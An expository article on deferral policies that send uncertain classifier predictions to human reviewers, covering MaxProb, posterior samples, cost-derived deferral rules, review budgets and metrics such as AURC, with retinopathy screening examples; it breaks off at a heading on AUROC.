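# Deferring uncertain predictions to humans: policies, uncertainty scores and how they are compared

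## Background: class probabilities, uncertainty and handing a case to a person

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, for example a photograph to a disease grade or a loan application to "repay" or "default". Most classifiers return an answer for every input, including those they are likely to get wrong. A deferral policy is a rule that keeps some of a classifier's predictions and sends the other cases to a person. Deferral helps when errors are concentrated in a minority of cases that the policy can identify in advance. Most policies identify these cases by ranking inputs on a measure of uncertainty. The measures range from a single subtraction on the classifier's output to statistics that need a hundred runs of the classifier.

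### From a photograph to a label

Screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, is a standard test case in this field. The disease is a leading cause of blindness among working-age people in developed countries, but early detection can prevent the loss of sight. Screening programmes photograph the back of the eye, but they don't have enough time to read all the photographs by hand. Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, trained a neural network on 35,126 of these photographs, which clinicians had graded from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most advanced). About 73% were grade 0. The team merged the five grades into two classes, healthy and diseased, and tested the network on another 53,576 photographs.

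The last layer of such a network produces one raw number per class. The softmax function turns these numbers into class probabilities, which are positive and sum to one. For one photograph, the result might be p(healthy | image) = 0.3 and p(diseased | image) = 0.7. The label is the class with the highest probability, here "diseased". With two classes, an image is therefore labelled "diseased" when p(diseased | image) is above 0.5. A clinic may want to lower this cut-off, since missing a disease usually does more harm than a needless check-up.

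A deferral policy uses a score and a threshold to decide which cases go to a person. Each case gets a deferral score, and the cases with the highest scores go to the person first. The simplest score, MaxProb, is one minus the highest class probability, so the photograph above scores 0.3. If the clinic sets the threshold at 0.25, a doctor reads that photograph. A photograph with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 scores only 0.05, so the clinic keeps the model's label.

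MaxProb, which is one minus the highest class probability, ignores which classes the model is choosing between. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, used four grades of retinopathy, of which only grades 2 and 3 require treatment. Suppose their model gives one photograph 0.55 on grade 0 and 0.45 on grade 1, and another 0.55 on grade 0 and 0.45 on grade 3. MaxProb is 0.45 for both, although only the second photograph carries a serious risk of a patient going home untreated.

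In the older literature, the part of the system that turns cases away is called the "rejector". *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes designs by how the rejector relates to the classifier. The rejector can filter inputs before they reach the classifier, work from the classifier's output, or be trained with the classifier as a single model. Thresholding MaxProb is the second design. It is practical because a clinic can add it to a network it already owns, but the rejector will be poor if the score is poor, even when the classifier is good.

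### Abstaining, deferring and escalating

A case the classifier does not decide can go to several places. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, distinguish three actions that are often all called "reject".

A system that abstains gives no answer, and in the theory of abstention the penalty for this is usually the same for every case. A system that defers to a human does produce an answer, which may be wrong, so the penalty for deferring depends on how good the person is at that case. A system can also defer to a larger model, for instance when a small model handles the easy inputs and passes on the rest. Engineers can run the larger model on as much labelled data as they like to learn where it fails, but human predictions typically exist for only a small sample of cases.

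A human may also have information that no model has. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, give the example of a doctor who has cared for a patient for years. They describe deferral as one of three ways to team a person with a model. In the second, the person decides after seeing the model's output, and in the third, a formula combines the person's prediction with the model's. Content moderation commonly uses deferral, with a model removing the obvious violations and people judging the ambiguous posts.

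Many experiments described as referral or deferral actually measure abstention. Leibig and colleagues computed accuracy on the photographs that the network kept, and no doctor read the rest as part of their test. That is a reasonable first step, but it doesn't show whether the clinic as a whole makes fewer mistakes.

Coverage is the share of cases left to the classifier, and selective risk is the average loss on those cases, usually the error rate. When Leibig and colleagues referred the most uncertain 20% of photographs, coverage was 80% and accuracy on the rest was at least 90%, so selective risk was at most 10%. Random referral is the natural baseline because, on average, it doesn't change the error rate. Referring 20% at random left accuracy at about 87%.

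Neither selective risk nor the share of cases kept means much alone. A policy can push selective risk close to zero by keeping almost nothing, so researchers look at both together. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) does this for a network that sorted small images into ten classes. The network was right on 93.5% of all images, and when the policy kept about 78% of them, the error rate on the kept images fell below 1%.

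### Posterior samples

A single network gives one set of class probabilities per photograph. These probabilities don't directly show how much they depend on randomness in training. Another network, trained on the same photographs from a different random start, might have given 0.4 where this one gave 0.7. To see that dependence, we need several probability vectors for the same input. These are called posterior samples, after the posterior in Bayesian statistics, which describes how plausible each possible model is given the data.

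The most direct way to get several class-probability vectors for a case is an ensemble. Engineers train several networks from different random starting weights and collect a vector from each. Training five networks takes about five times as much computation as training one.

Dropout requires less computation. It began as a training technique that switches off a random subset of a network's units at each step to stop the network from memorising its training data. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani showed that leaving dropout on at prediction time gives approximate posterior samples, because each run uses a different random subset of units. This also works on networks already trained with dropout.

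A Bayesian neural network accounts for uncertainty from the start of training by learning a distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. Each prediction then uses a new set of weights drawn from that distribution. The exact distribution can't be computed for all but very small networks, so training fits a simpler approximation. Toure and Stephens drew 30 samples per photograph from such a network. They repeated the experiment with dropout and with a five-member ensemble, and the ranking of their deferral scores changed with the method used to produce the samples.

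The average of the samples gives the class probabilities that determine the label, and their spread gives a measure of uncertainty. In one example from Leibig and colleagues, the average probability of disease was 0.36 with a standard deviation of 0.14, and the resulting label, "healthy", was correct. In another, the average was 0.68 with a standard deviation of 0.27, and the label "diseased" was wrong. Across the test set, the spread tended to be larger for wrong predictions. Photographs with the same softmax probability could have quite different spreads, so the spread added information that the ordinary output lacked.

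### Two sources of uncertainty

Researchers divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and a better model would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model could remove it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate aleatoric uncertainty with a coin flip, where even the best possible model of a fair coin gives heads and tails a probability of one half each. Their example of epistemic uncertainty is whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili would also give each answer a probability of one half, but could look the word up in a dictionary.

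Posterior samples can help distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two photographs each have an average disease probability of 0.5. For the first, every sampled network gives a probability close to 0.5, so the image is borderline under all of them. For the second, half the networks give probabilities near 0.05 and half near 0.95, so their predictions are confident but conflicting. MaxProb is 0.5 for both photographs because it is computed from the averages. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that this difference may not matter when someone must decide immediately, but it can matter when the decision can be refused or delayed, as it can with deferral.

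The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on which inputs and which family of models one takes as given. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the example of a coin toss: someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance, so the uncertainty would then count as epistemic. Similarly, two groups of patients who look alike in one photograph may be easy to tell apart once the clinic adds a second measurement.

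In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) questions the promise that more data will help. In Young's construction, a hidden fact determines the label for one type of input, but all the training data come from another type, which that fact doesn't affect. More of the same data cannot reduce the uncertainty, but one example of the missing type removes it. A clinic that photographs only adults has a similar problem with children. Young also proves that disagreement within an ensemble can be a poor guide to uncertainty. Under some training conditions it shrinks to zero while real uncertainty remains, and under others it reflects the scale of the random starting weights, which the engineer chooses.

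Work on rejection uses a similar pair of terms. Ambiguity rejection applies to cases near the boundary between classes, and novelty rejection applies to cases unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph from a broken camera. Ruggieri and Pugnana match ambiguity with aleatoric uncertainty and novelty with epistemic uncertainty. The match is rough, since Hendrickx and colleagues also count as ambiguous the cases that a model gets wrong because it is too simple for the task. A better model would fix those errors.

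Calibration is separate from both kinds of uncertainty. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the photographs given a 0.8 probability of disease do show disease. Rabanser (2025) points out in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that a correction that keeps the scores in the same order cannot fix a bad ranking, so the same 20% of photographs would still go to the doctor.

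### A short history

In 1957 C. K. Chow, working on pattern recognition, assigned a fixed penalty to refusing to answer and looked for the rule with the lowest expected penalty. That rule is to answer when the highest class probability clears a threshold that depends on the penalties, and to refuse otherwise. This is MaxProb with a cut-off. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, then derived a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate under the best rule. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, worked out how rejections change the known limits on a classifier's error. Chow's result assumes that the true class probabilities are known, but a trained network only estimates them.

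Geifman and El-Yaniv brought the subject to deep networks in 2017. They argued that in many applications, such as a self-driving system that hands control back to the driver, nobody can sensibly quantify how bad errors and refusals are. Their method instead takes a target error rate from the user and searches for a threshold on a trained network's score that meets the target with high probability.

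Learning to defer hands a case to a person when the person is more likely than the model to be right, whereas earlier methods did so when the model was likely to be wrong. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel introduced the approach in 2018. It uses data on the human's accuracy to train the part of the system that decides who should predict. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) divides the later work into methods that train the classifier and deferral rule together and methods that add a deferral rule to an already trained classifier. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) traces the extension from one expert to several, and then to experts not in the training data.

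MaxProb, the highest softmax probability, has stayed in use, but the evidence on it conflicts. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared it with the spread of dropout samples and found that the two performed almost identically on small images. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the error rate at 60% coverage was 10% with MaxProb and more than 20% with dropout spread. In the same year, Leibig and colleagues reported the reverse for eye photographs, where dropout spread improved accuracy steadily and the ordinary softmax output gave no consistent gain. Their network had dropout after every convolutional layer, while Geifman and El-Yaniv used it only in the last fully connected layer, which may explain part of the disagreement.

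*A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (2019) reported results that favour dropout. All methods performed equally well when the network classified every photograph, but methods based on posterior samples did better than the plain network once uncertain photographs went to a doctor. The dropout method ranked photographs by predictive entropy, a measure of how evenly the averaged probabilities are spread. With two classes, this gives the same ranking as MaxProb on the same averages, so dropout's advantage must have come from averaging a hundred samples rather than from the score.

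More recent results are also mixed. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) ran a benchmark on ImageNet and found a single ordinary network "highly competitive" at choosing which predictions to keep, though several other methods clearly beat it at spotting unfamiliar images. Toure and Stephens counted only missed cases of serious disease, and MaxProb ranked ninth of ten policies on that measure. These studies differ in their data, networks and measures, and any of these differences could determine which method does best. It is still unclear whether a score that carries more information than MaxProb improves deferral, and how one would tell.

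## Deriving the deferral rule from the costs

How good a deferral policy is depends on the costs assigned to mistakes and reviews. Once a clinic has assigned costs to its mistakes and its doctors' time, it can find the best policy by comparing the expected cost of keeping the model's label with the expected cost of a review for each photograph. MaxProb is the best possible score under one set of assumptions about costs and reviewers, but it puts cases in the wrong order under others.

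### Chow's rule

Suppose every wrong label costs 1, a correct label costs nothing, and every review costs c. Suppose also that the reviewer is always right and that the class probabilities are correct, so the fraction of photographs like this one that show disease is p(diseased | image).

If the classifier keeps a case and gives it label k, the label is wrong with probability 1 − p(k | image). A mistake costs 1, so this is also the expected cost. The most probable class has the lowest expected cost, which is MaxProb. A review costs c, so the clinic should defer the case when MaxProb exceeds c and keep it when MaxProb is below c. When MaxProb equals c, the two choices have the same expected cost. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) states Chow's rule with ties going to the reviewer.

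Only the ratio of the two costs matters. If a wrong label costs a clinic 500 dollars and a doctor's reading costs 100, c is 0.2. With two classes, the model then labels a photograph "diseased" when the probability of disease is above 0.8 and "healthy" when it is below 0.2, and a doctor reads everything in between. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that the exact probability outside this band doesn't matter as long as it falls on the right side of the thresholds. For example, 0.88 and 0.96 both lead to the label "diseased".

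A review can also cost too much to be worthwhile for any case. With two classes, MaxProb never exceeds 0.5, so a clinic should defer nothing when c is 0.5 or more. With four grades of retinopathy, the limit is 0.75.

### Why MaxProb is the best score when all errors cost the same

Chow's rule gives a threshold for one review price, but the same ranking of cases works for every price. If reviews become cheaper, the clinic lowers the threshold and the doctor reviews additional cases along with all the earlier ones. No other ranking does better. Suppose a policy reviews a photograph with MaxProb 0.1 and keeps one with MaxProb 0.3. Swapping the two uses the same number of reviews and lowers the expected number of errors by 0.2.

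Predictive entropy can fail this test when there are three or more classes. A case with class probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has an entropy of 0.69 (using natural logarithms), while one with 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 has an entropy of 0.95, so an entropy policy defers the second case first. But the classifier is wrong more often on the first case (50% of the time) than on the second (40%).

Under these assumptions, disagreement among posterior samples does not affect the decision to defer either. The expected cost of a label is an average over the samples, so it depends only on the averaged probabilities. Keeping a photograph with an average disease probability of 0.5 has an expected cost of 0.5 whether the samples agree or conflict. A score built on epistemic uncertainty can therefore beat MaxProb only where an assumption fails. For example, the averaged probabilities might be wrong in a way that the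 disagreement reveals, or reviewers might help more on some cases than on others.

Chow's rule relies on the strong assumption that the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Suppose a network reports 0.9 for grade 0 on photographs where it is right only 75% of the time, while its probabilities for the other grades are accurate. With c at 0.2, Chow's single threshold keeps these photographs, even though their 25% error rate exceeds c. A stricter threshold for grade 0 alone sends them to the doctor without changing the decisions for the other grades.

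### A reviewer who makes mistakes

If the reviewer is wrong on 10% of cases and each mistake also costs 1, a review costs c plus 0.1 on average. With c = 0.2, the threshold therefore rises to 0.3. The clinic should defer a photograph with MaxProb 0.25 to a perfect reviewer, who costs 0.2, but keep it if the reviewer is fallible and costs 0.3. If the reviewer were wrong 40% of the time, a review would cost 0.6 on average, and with two classes no photograph would be worth deferring.

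Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the cost of deferral as a fixed amount plus the probability that the expert errs. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, prove the corresponding result for training, that if the human's loss is the same on every case, learning to defer reduces to ordinary rejection with that loss added to the penalty. The ranking of cases doesn't change, so MaxProb remains the best score and only the threshold moves.

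A clinic may also regard a machine's mistake as worse than a doctor's, because it is harder to notice or because patients mind it more. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) therefore multiplies the algorithm's errors by a factor λ. Keeping a case then costs λ times MaxProb, and the threshold becomes the cost of a review divided by λ. With λ = 2, the threshold of 0.3 falls to 0.15.

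In practice the clinic has to estimate both the class probabilities and the reviewer's error rate. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that, for a review fee of 0.2, the resulting extra loss per case is at most 1.2 times the average error in the class probabilities, summed over the classes, plus twice the average error in the estimate of the reviewer's error rate. If those two averages are 0.04 and 0.03, the bound is about 0.11. The actual extra loss can be much smaller, since an error that leaves a case on the same side of the threshold adds no loss.

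### Unequal costs

In screening, a missed disease and a false alarm have different costs. Let C(y, k) be the cost of giving label k to a case whose true class is y. The expected cost of label k is the sum, over all classes y, of p(y | image) × C(y, k). The classifier should use the label with the lowest expected cost, and the clinic should defer the case if a review costs less than the expected cost of that label. Chow's rule is the special case in which C is 1 for every mistake.

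In this example, a model labels each case safe or critical. A missed critical case costs 10, a false alarm costs 1, and a review by a perfect reviewer costs 0.5. If p is the probability that a case is critical, the expected cost is 10p for calling it safe and 1 − p for calling it critical. Case A has p = 0.08 and case B has p = 0.60.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being critical | 0.08 | 0.60 |
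| Expected cost of "safe" | 0.80 | 6.00 |
| Expected cost of "critical" | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Cost of a review | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best action | Defer | Keep, label "critical" |
| MaxProb | 0.08 | 0.40 |

The lowest-cost label for case A is "safe", at 0.80, and a review saves 0.30. For case B, the lowest-cost label is "critical", at 0.40, and a review would add 0.10. MaxProb ranks B ahead of A for review, so any threshold that sends A to the doctor also sends B. A threshold between their scores defers only B, which is the wrong decision for both cases.

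The two labels cost the same when 10p = 1 − p, which gives p = 1/11, or about 0.091. Charoenphakdee and colleagues give the same cut-off in general form for unequal costs, with the two costs rescaled to sum to one. Keeping a case has its highest cost at this point, about 0.91, so the photograph most worth reviewing is one that the model gives a 91% probability of being safe. The deferral band runs from p = 0.05, where 10p reaches 0.5, to p = 0.50, where 1 − p falls to 0.5.

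The cut-off between the two labels matters as well as the deferral band. If a review cost 0.7 instead of 0.5, the band would shrink to between 0.07 and 0.30. A photograph with p = 0.40 would then stay with the model, which should label it critical, at an expected cost of 0.60. A model that labels each photograph with its most probable class would label it safe, at an expected cost of 4.

A fallible reviewer has a larger effect here than under equal costs. Suppose the doctor misses 10% of critical cases and raises a false alarm on 10% of safe ones. A review then has an expected cost of 0.5 + 10 × 0.1 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p). This increases with p because a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, whereas under equal costs it would be the same for every case. For case A, the review costs 0.67, still below 0.80, so the clinic should defer it. But the deferral band shrinks from 0.05–0.50 to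 about 0.07–0.21.

The cost rule also separates the two photographs, described using Toure and Stephens' grades, that MaxProb scores the same. One is split 0.55 to 0.45 between grades 0 and 1, and the other is split the same way between grades 0 and 3. If confusing grades 0 and 1 costs 1, keeping the first photograph has an expected cost of 0.45, less than the 0.5 for a review. For the second, the expected cost is 4.5 for predicting grade 0 and 0.55 for predicting grade 3. Both exceed the cost of a review, so the clinic should defer it. The rule needs only a table of costs and one vector of class probabilities, with no posterior samples. A structured score that beats MaxProb at catching dangerous misses may therefore do so because it includes information about which classes are dangerous, and a fair comparison would give the simple method the same costs.

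High costs make the rule sensitive to small errors in the probabilities. If the network's output for case A were 0.04 instead of 0.08, the expected cost of "safe" would drop from 0.80 to 0.40, and the clinic would send the patient home without a review.

### When human accuracy varies by case

Real reviewers are better at some cases than others. Suppose again that all errors cost the same, and let h be the probability that the human is right on cases like this one. The expected error is 1 − h if the clinic defers and one minus the model's top probability if it keeps the case. If review is free, the clinic should defer when h exceeds the top probability. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that this rule minimises the combined error of the human and model. If a review costs c, the clinic should defer when h exceeds the top probability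 by more than c.

Madras and colleagues give the example of a model for detecting melanoma that does badly on tumours without pigment. A policy based on the model's uncertainty sends these to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. Suppose the model is right on 60% of unpigmented tumours and the doctor on 55%, while on some other type the model is right 90% of the time and the doctor 99%. Deferring an unpigmented tumour adds 0.05 expected errors, and deferring one of the other type removes 0.09. MaxProb is 0.40 for the first type and 0.10 for the second, so it wrongly ranks unpigmented tumours first for deferral.

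*Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) shows that, for squared error, the doctors' average opinion is not enough to estimate h. Suppose a photograph's true grade is 2, and half the doctors say 1 while the other half say 3. Their average is right, but every doctor is off by one grade. Since the clinic sends the photograph to one doctor, it needs to know how much doctors disagree on that kind of case.

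If the model's probabilities are correct, a human who uses only the photograph cannot do better than the model. Suppose the probabilities are 0.7 for diseased and 0.3 for healthy, and a doctor says "diseased" for such photographs with probability q. The doctor is right with probability 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which is at most 0.7. Nalisnick and colleagues use the general form of this expression, a weighted average of the class probabilities, and explain that a human's accuracy can exceed the highest class probability only if the human uses information that the model lacks.

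Such information can make a human much more accurate than the model. Suppose the model correctly gives each class a probability of 0.5 for a set of photographs. Half of the patients have a long record of high blood sugar, and 90% of these have the disease, compared with 10% of the rest. A doctor who reads the record is right 90% of the time, while the model can't do better than 50%. Even without extra information, a human can be more accurate than a network if the network's probabilities are poor, for instance because it had little training data.

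The deferral policy usually lacks the extra information too. Suppose a model is right on 80% of a certain kind of photograph. The doctor is right on 95% of them when earlier photographs of the same patient are available and on 55% when they aren't, and half the patients have earlier photographs available. The doctor's average is 75%, so a policy based only on the new photograph leaves every case to the model, and the clinic is right 80% of the time. If the policy could also use whether earlier photographs are available, it would defer the cases that have them to the doctor, and the clinic would be right 87.5% of the time. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this kind of loss disappears only if the hidden information never changes who is more likely to be right. In this example, the clinic could avoid the loss by recording whether earlier photographs are available and adding that to the policy's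 input.

They also find a tension in deferral. An optimal policy must identify exactly the cases on which the human is better. The more specialised the human's knowledge, the more of it the policy needs, and a policy with enough of it could make the predictions itself.

### When confidence alone is enough

MaxProb measures only the first decision-maker's chance of being right. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues studied when this is enough in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023). They analysed cascades, in which a small model defers to a larger one, but their mathematics also applies when the second decision-maker is a person. The optimal rule is to pass a case on when the second decision-maker's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than the cost of using the second.

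Deferring the least confident cases first gives the same results as this rule, at every deferral rate, if it puts the cases in the same order as the difference between the two chances. This happens when the second decision-maker's error rate is constant, and it can also happen when the error rate varies. For example, if the second is right 95% of the time where the first is right 90% of the time, and 80% where the first is right 60%, the second's advantage is 5 points in the more confident group and 20 in the less confident one, so ranking by confidence still works.

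Specialist models can break this ordering. Jitkrittum and colleagues paired a small network trained on all the ImageNet classes with a larger network trained on the 119 dog classes plus a varying share of the other images. When the larger network was trained on all the other images, a rule that compared both networks' confidence did little better than a rule that used only the small network's confidence. When it was trained on only 4% or 2% of them, the comparison rule was clearly more accurate because it passed only the dog photographs to the larger network. The other rule also passed on difficult photographs of other things, which the larger network was likely to get wrong.

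Label noise causes a different problem by wasting deferrals. In an experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the team gave random labels to the training images of 10 or 25 classes. The first network had low confidence on images from those classes and deferred them to the second, which did equally badly. A clinic would waste deferrals in the same way on photographs too blurred for any reviewer to read.

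Confidence also failed when the mix of classes changed between training and use. The team trained both networks on 500 images for each common class and 50 for each rare one, then tested them on equal numbers of every class. The larger network did better on the rare classes, so those images were the ones to pass on, but the smaller network's confidence was a poor guide to which images the larger one would handle better.

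Comparing the confidence of both decision-makers requires consulting the second on every case, which a cascade is meant to avoid. If the second is a doctor, the doctor would have to read every photograph. The team therefore also trained a small network to predict the second model's advantage from the first model's output. It beat plain confidence in all three problem settings, though one version overfitted badly when the dog specialist was trained on 8% of the non-dog images. When both networks were generalists, confidence was already hard to beat.

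All the second decision-makers in these experiments were neural networks. Under this analysis, a clinic needs to know whether its doctors' advantage over the model is largest where the model is least confident, and it can find that out only from data on those doctors.

### A fixed number of reviews

Many clinics have no agreed price for a review but know how many photographs their doctors can read. Suppose there are 1,000 photographs and time for 200 readings. The benefit of reviewing a photograph is the expected cost of keeping the model's prediction minus the expected cost of the human's mistakes. The best use of the budget is to review the 200 photographs with the largest benefit, by the same swapping argument as before. Okati and colleagues prove more generally that the optimal policy under a cap on reviews is to defer a case when the model's loss exceeds the human's by more than a threshold.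 The threshold is never below zero, so part of the budget goes unused if the human would do worse than the model on the remaining cases.

The budget implies a cost per review. If the 200th photograph has a benefit of 0.12, the clinic behaves as if each review cost about 0.12. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) shows that the optimal strategy has the same form whether the user sets a cost for rejection, a limit on the error rate or a minimum coverage. The classifier rejects cases whose uncertainty score is above a threshold, keeps those below it, and chooses at random for cases exactly at the threshold.

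With a fixed budget, the clinic therefore doesn't need to choose c, but it still has to decide how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. With a perfect reviewer, the benefit is 0.80 for case A and 0.40 for case B, so A comes first. If all errors are equally bad, the benefit is MaxProb and B comes first.

Raghu and colleagues tested this kind of ranking on retinal photographs that several doctors had graded independently. The error rate was about 5.5% for doctors alone, about 4% for the algorithm alone, and about 3.5% when the photographs were divided between them. Dividing them by the simple score m(1 − m), where m is the algorithm's estimated probability of disease, already improved on full automation. With two classes, this score ranks cases exactly as MaxProb does. Using separate predictors of the algorithm's error and the doctors' error did better still.

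Part of this gain came from having more doctors read each remaining photograph. If doctors can provide an average of one reading per photograph, automating half of the photographs allows two readings of each of the others. The human error rate therefore depends on how many photographs the algorithm handles, so the best ranking can change with the share automated. The algorithm made no errors on about 40% of the photographs, so even a clinic that weighs machine errors very heavily could safely automate many of them, provided it can identify them in advance.

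The measure a clinic chooses to optimise can change the ranking of cases for review, even when the reviewer is perfect. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) consider a two-class model with a fixed review budget and a calibrated probability p that each case is positive. If the aim is accuracy, the value of a review is the smaller of p and 1 − p, so the doctor should read the cases nearest to 0.5. The clinic may instead aim for the highest F1, which combines the share of positive labels that are correct with the share of positive cases found. The best cut-off for labels is then half the F1 achieved, so a model with a best F1 of 0.6 should label cases positive from 0.3 upwards. The cases most worth reviewing are no longer centred on 0.5, and they may extend further on one side of the cut-off than on the other.

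## Measuring deferral performance

The cost rule depends on estimates of the class probabilities and the reviewer's accuracy, so researchers test deferral scores on cases whose true classes they know. They use several measures, which can rank the same two scores differently. Some depend only on how well a score ranks the classifier's errors, while others also improve when the classifier makes fewer errors. None of the measures below uses the reviewers' answers, so they can't show how well the human and model perform together.

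### Ten predictions and two rankings

Suppose a classifier labels ten photographs and gets two wrong, so its error rate is 20%. Two deferral scores rank the ten predictions from most to least confident. Score A ranks the errors 1st and 10th, and score B ranks them 5th and 6th. A policy that keeps four predictions uses those ranked 1 to 4 and sends the other six photographs to a doctor.

| Photographs kept | Errors kept (A) | Selective risk (A) | Errors kept (B) | Selective risk (B) |
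|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.200 | 1 | 0.200 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.167 | 2 | 0.333 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.143 | 2 | 0.286 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.125 | 2 | 0.250 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.111 | 2 | 0.222 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.200 | 2 | 0.200 |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. A's curve starts at 1 and falls to 0.111 at 90% coverage, while B's stays at zero up to 40% coverage and then jumps. Both end at 0.2 because at full coverage the classifier keeps every prediction, so the score has no effect. Random deferral gives a flat line at 0.2 on average.

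The accuracy-rejection curve shows the same information in reverse, plotting accuracy on the kept cases against the share the classifier hands over. For example, when A hands over 10% of the photographs, its accuracy on the rest is 89%.

Both curves depend on the classifier's accuracy as well as on how well the score ranks its predictions. A more accurate classifier has a lower risk-coverage curve even if the score is no better at separating errors from correct predictions. Selective risk also includes errors that even the best possible predictor would make. Regret-coverage curves exclude these errors.

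### Performance at a single threshold

A clinic that knows its doctors can read 20% of the photographs needs only one point on the curve, the risk at 80% coverage. That risk is 12.5% for A and 25% for B. At 40% coverage the order reverses, and the risk is 25% for A and zero for B. Risk at a fixed coverage is easy to explain, but it doesn't show how a score performs with a different number of doctors.

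The classifier's accuracy limits what any score can achieve at a given coverage. If the classifier is right on a share p of all cases and keeps a share c, its accuracy on the kept cases cannot exceed p/c. In the example, the limit at 90% coverage is 0.8/0.9, or 89%, which A reaches. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit as a first check before comparing scores. It reports tests of eight small language models on patients with very rare diseases, in which the best model put the right diagnosis first in only 4.6% of cases. At 10% coverage, even a perfect ranking would therefore give at most 46% accuracy. A clinic that needs 50% accuracy at that coverage must find a better model or relax its target, because changing the score cannot raise the limit.

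A clinic can instead set a limit on risk and measure how many cases the classifier can keep. With a limit of 15%, A can keep 90% of the photographs and B can keep 40%. With a limit of 10%, A can keep none and B can keep 40%. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses this measure, over a range of risk limits, for software that identifies molecules from mass spectra. Coverage at a fixed risk depends on both accuracy and ranking, as does risk at a fixed coverage.

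### Averaging over all coverage levels

Researchers who develop new scores usually don't know which coverage a future user will choose, so they average over all of them. AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the most common such average. With ten cases, it is the mean of the ten selective risks in the table:

AURC of A = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/9 + 2/10) / 10 = 3.029 / 10 = 0.303

AURC of B = (0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 1/5 + 2/6 + 2/7 + 2/8 + 2/9 + 2/10) / 10 = 1.491 / 10 = 0.149

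Lower AURC is better, so B looks about twice as good as A. The difference comes from where the errors rank. An error at rank 1 is among the kept cases at every coverage, so it adds 1 to the risk when the classifier keeps one case, 1/2 when it keeps two, and so on. Its contribution to the AURC is the average of these, (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10) / 10, or 0.293. An error at rank 10 counts only at full coverage and contributes 0.01, so nearly all of A's AURC comes from one confident mistake. B's errors contribute 0.085 and 0.065.

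AURC depends on accuracy as well as ranking. Excess AURC is meant to remove the effect of accuracy by subtracting the AURC of a perfect ranking. In the example, a perfect ranking puts the errors at ranks 9 and 10 and has an AURC of (1/9 + 2/10) / 10, or 0.031. Excess AURC is therefore 0.272 for A and 0.118 for B.

Subtracting the AURC of a perfect ranking doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy. On a large test set, a random ranking has an excess AURC of about 0.18 for a classifier that is right 80% of the time, and about 0.09 for one that is right 90% of the time. The more accurate classifier gets the lower, better value even though the two rankings are equally useless.

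Luís Felipe Cattelan and Danilo Silva introduced normalised AURC in 2023. It divides excess AURC by the gap between the AURCs of random and perfect ranking, so a perfect ranking has a value of 0 and a random one averages 1, whatever the accuracy. In the example, the gap is 0.2 − 0.031 = 0.169, which gives 1.61 for A, worse than random, and 0.70 for B, better than random. For a fixed set of predictions, AURC, excess AURC and normalised AURC always put uncertainty scores in the same order, since they differ only by a fixed shift and rescaling.

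The value of AURC also depends on how researchers compute it. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins neighbouring points on the curve with straight lines and divides the area by the width of the coverage range. With that method, A's AURC would be 0.270 and B's 0.155. The difference between ways of computing AURC shrinks as test sets grow, but it makes values from different papers hard to compare when test sets are small.

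Tied scores also need a rule, because many networks give a large share of inputs a probability that rounds to 1. *ShiftGuard* (2026) uses the risk expected if the cases within each tied group were ordered at random, so that their order in the data file doesn't affect the result.

### AUROC for detecting errors

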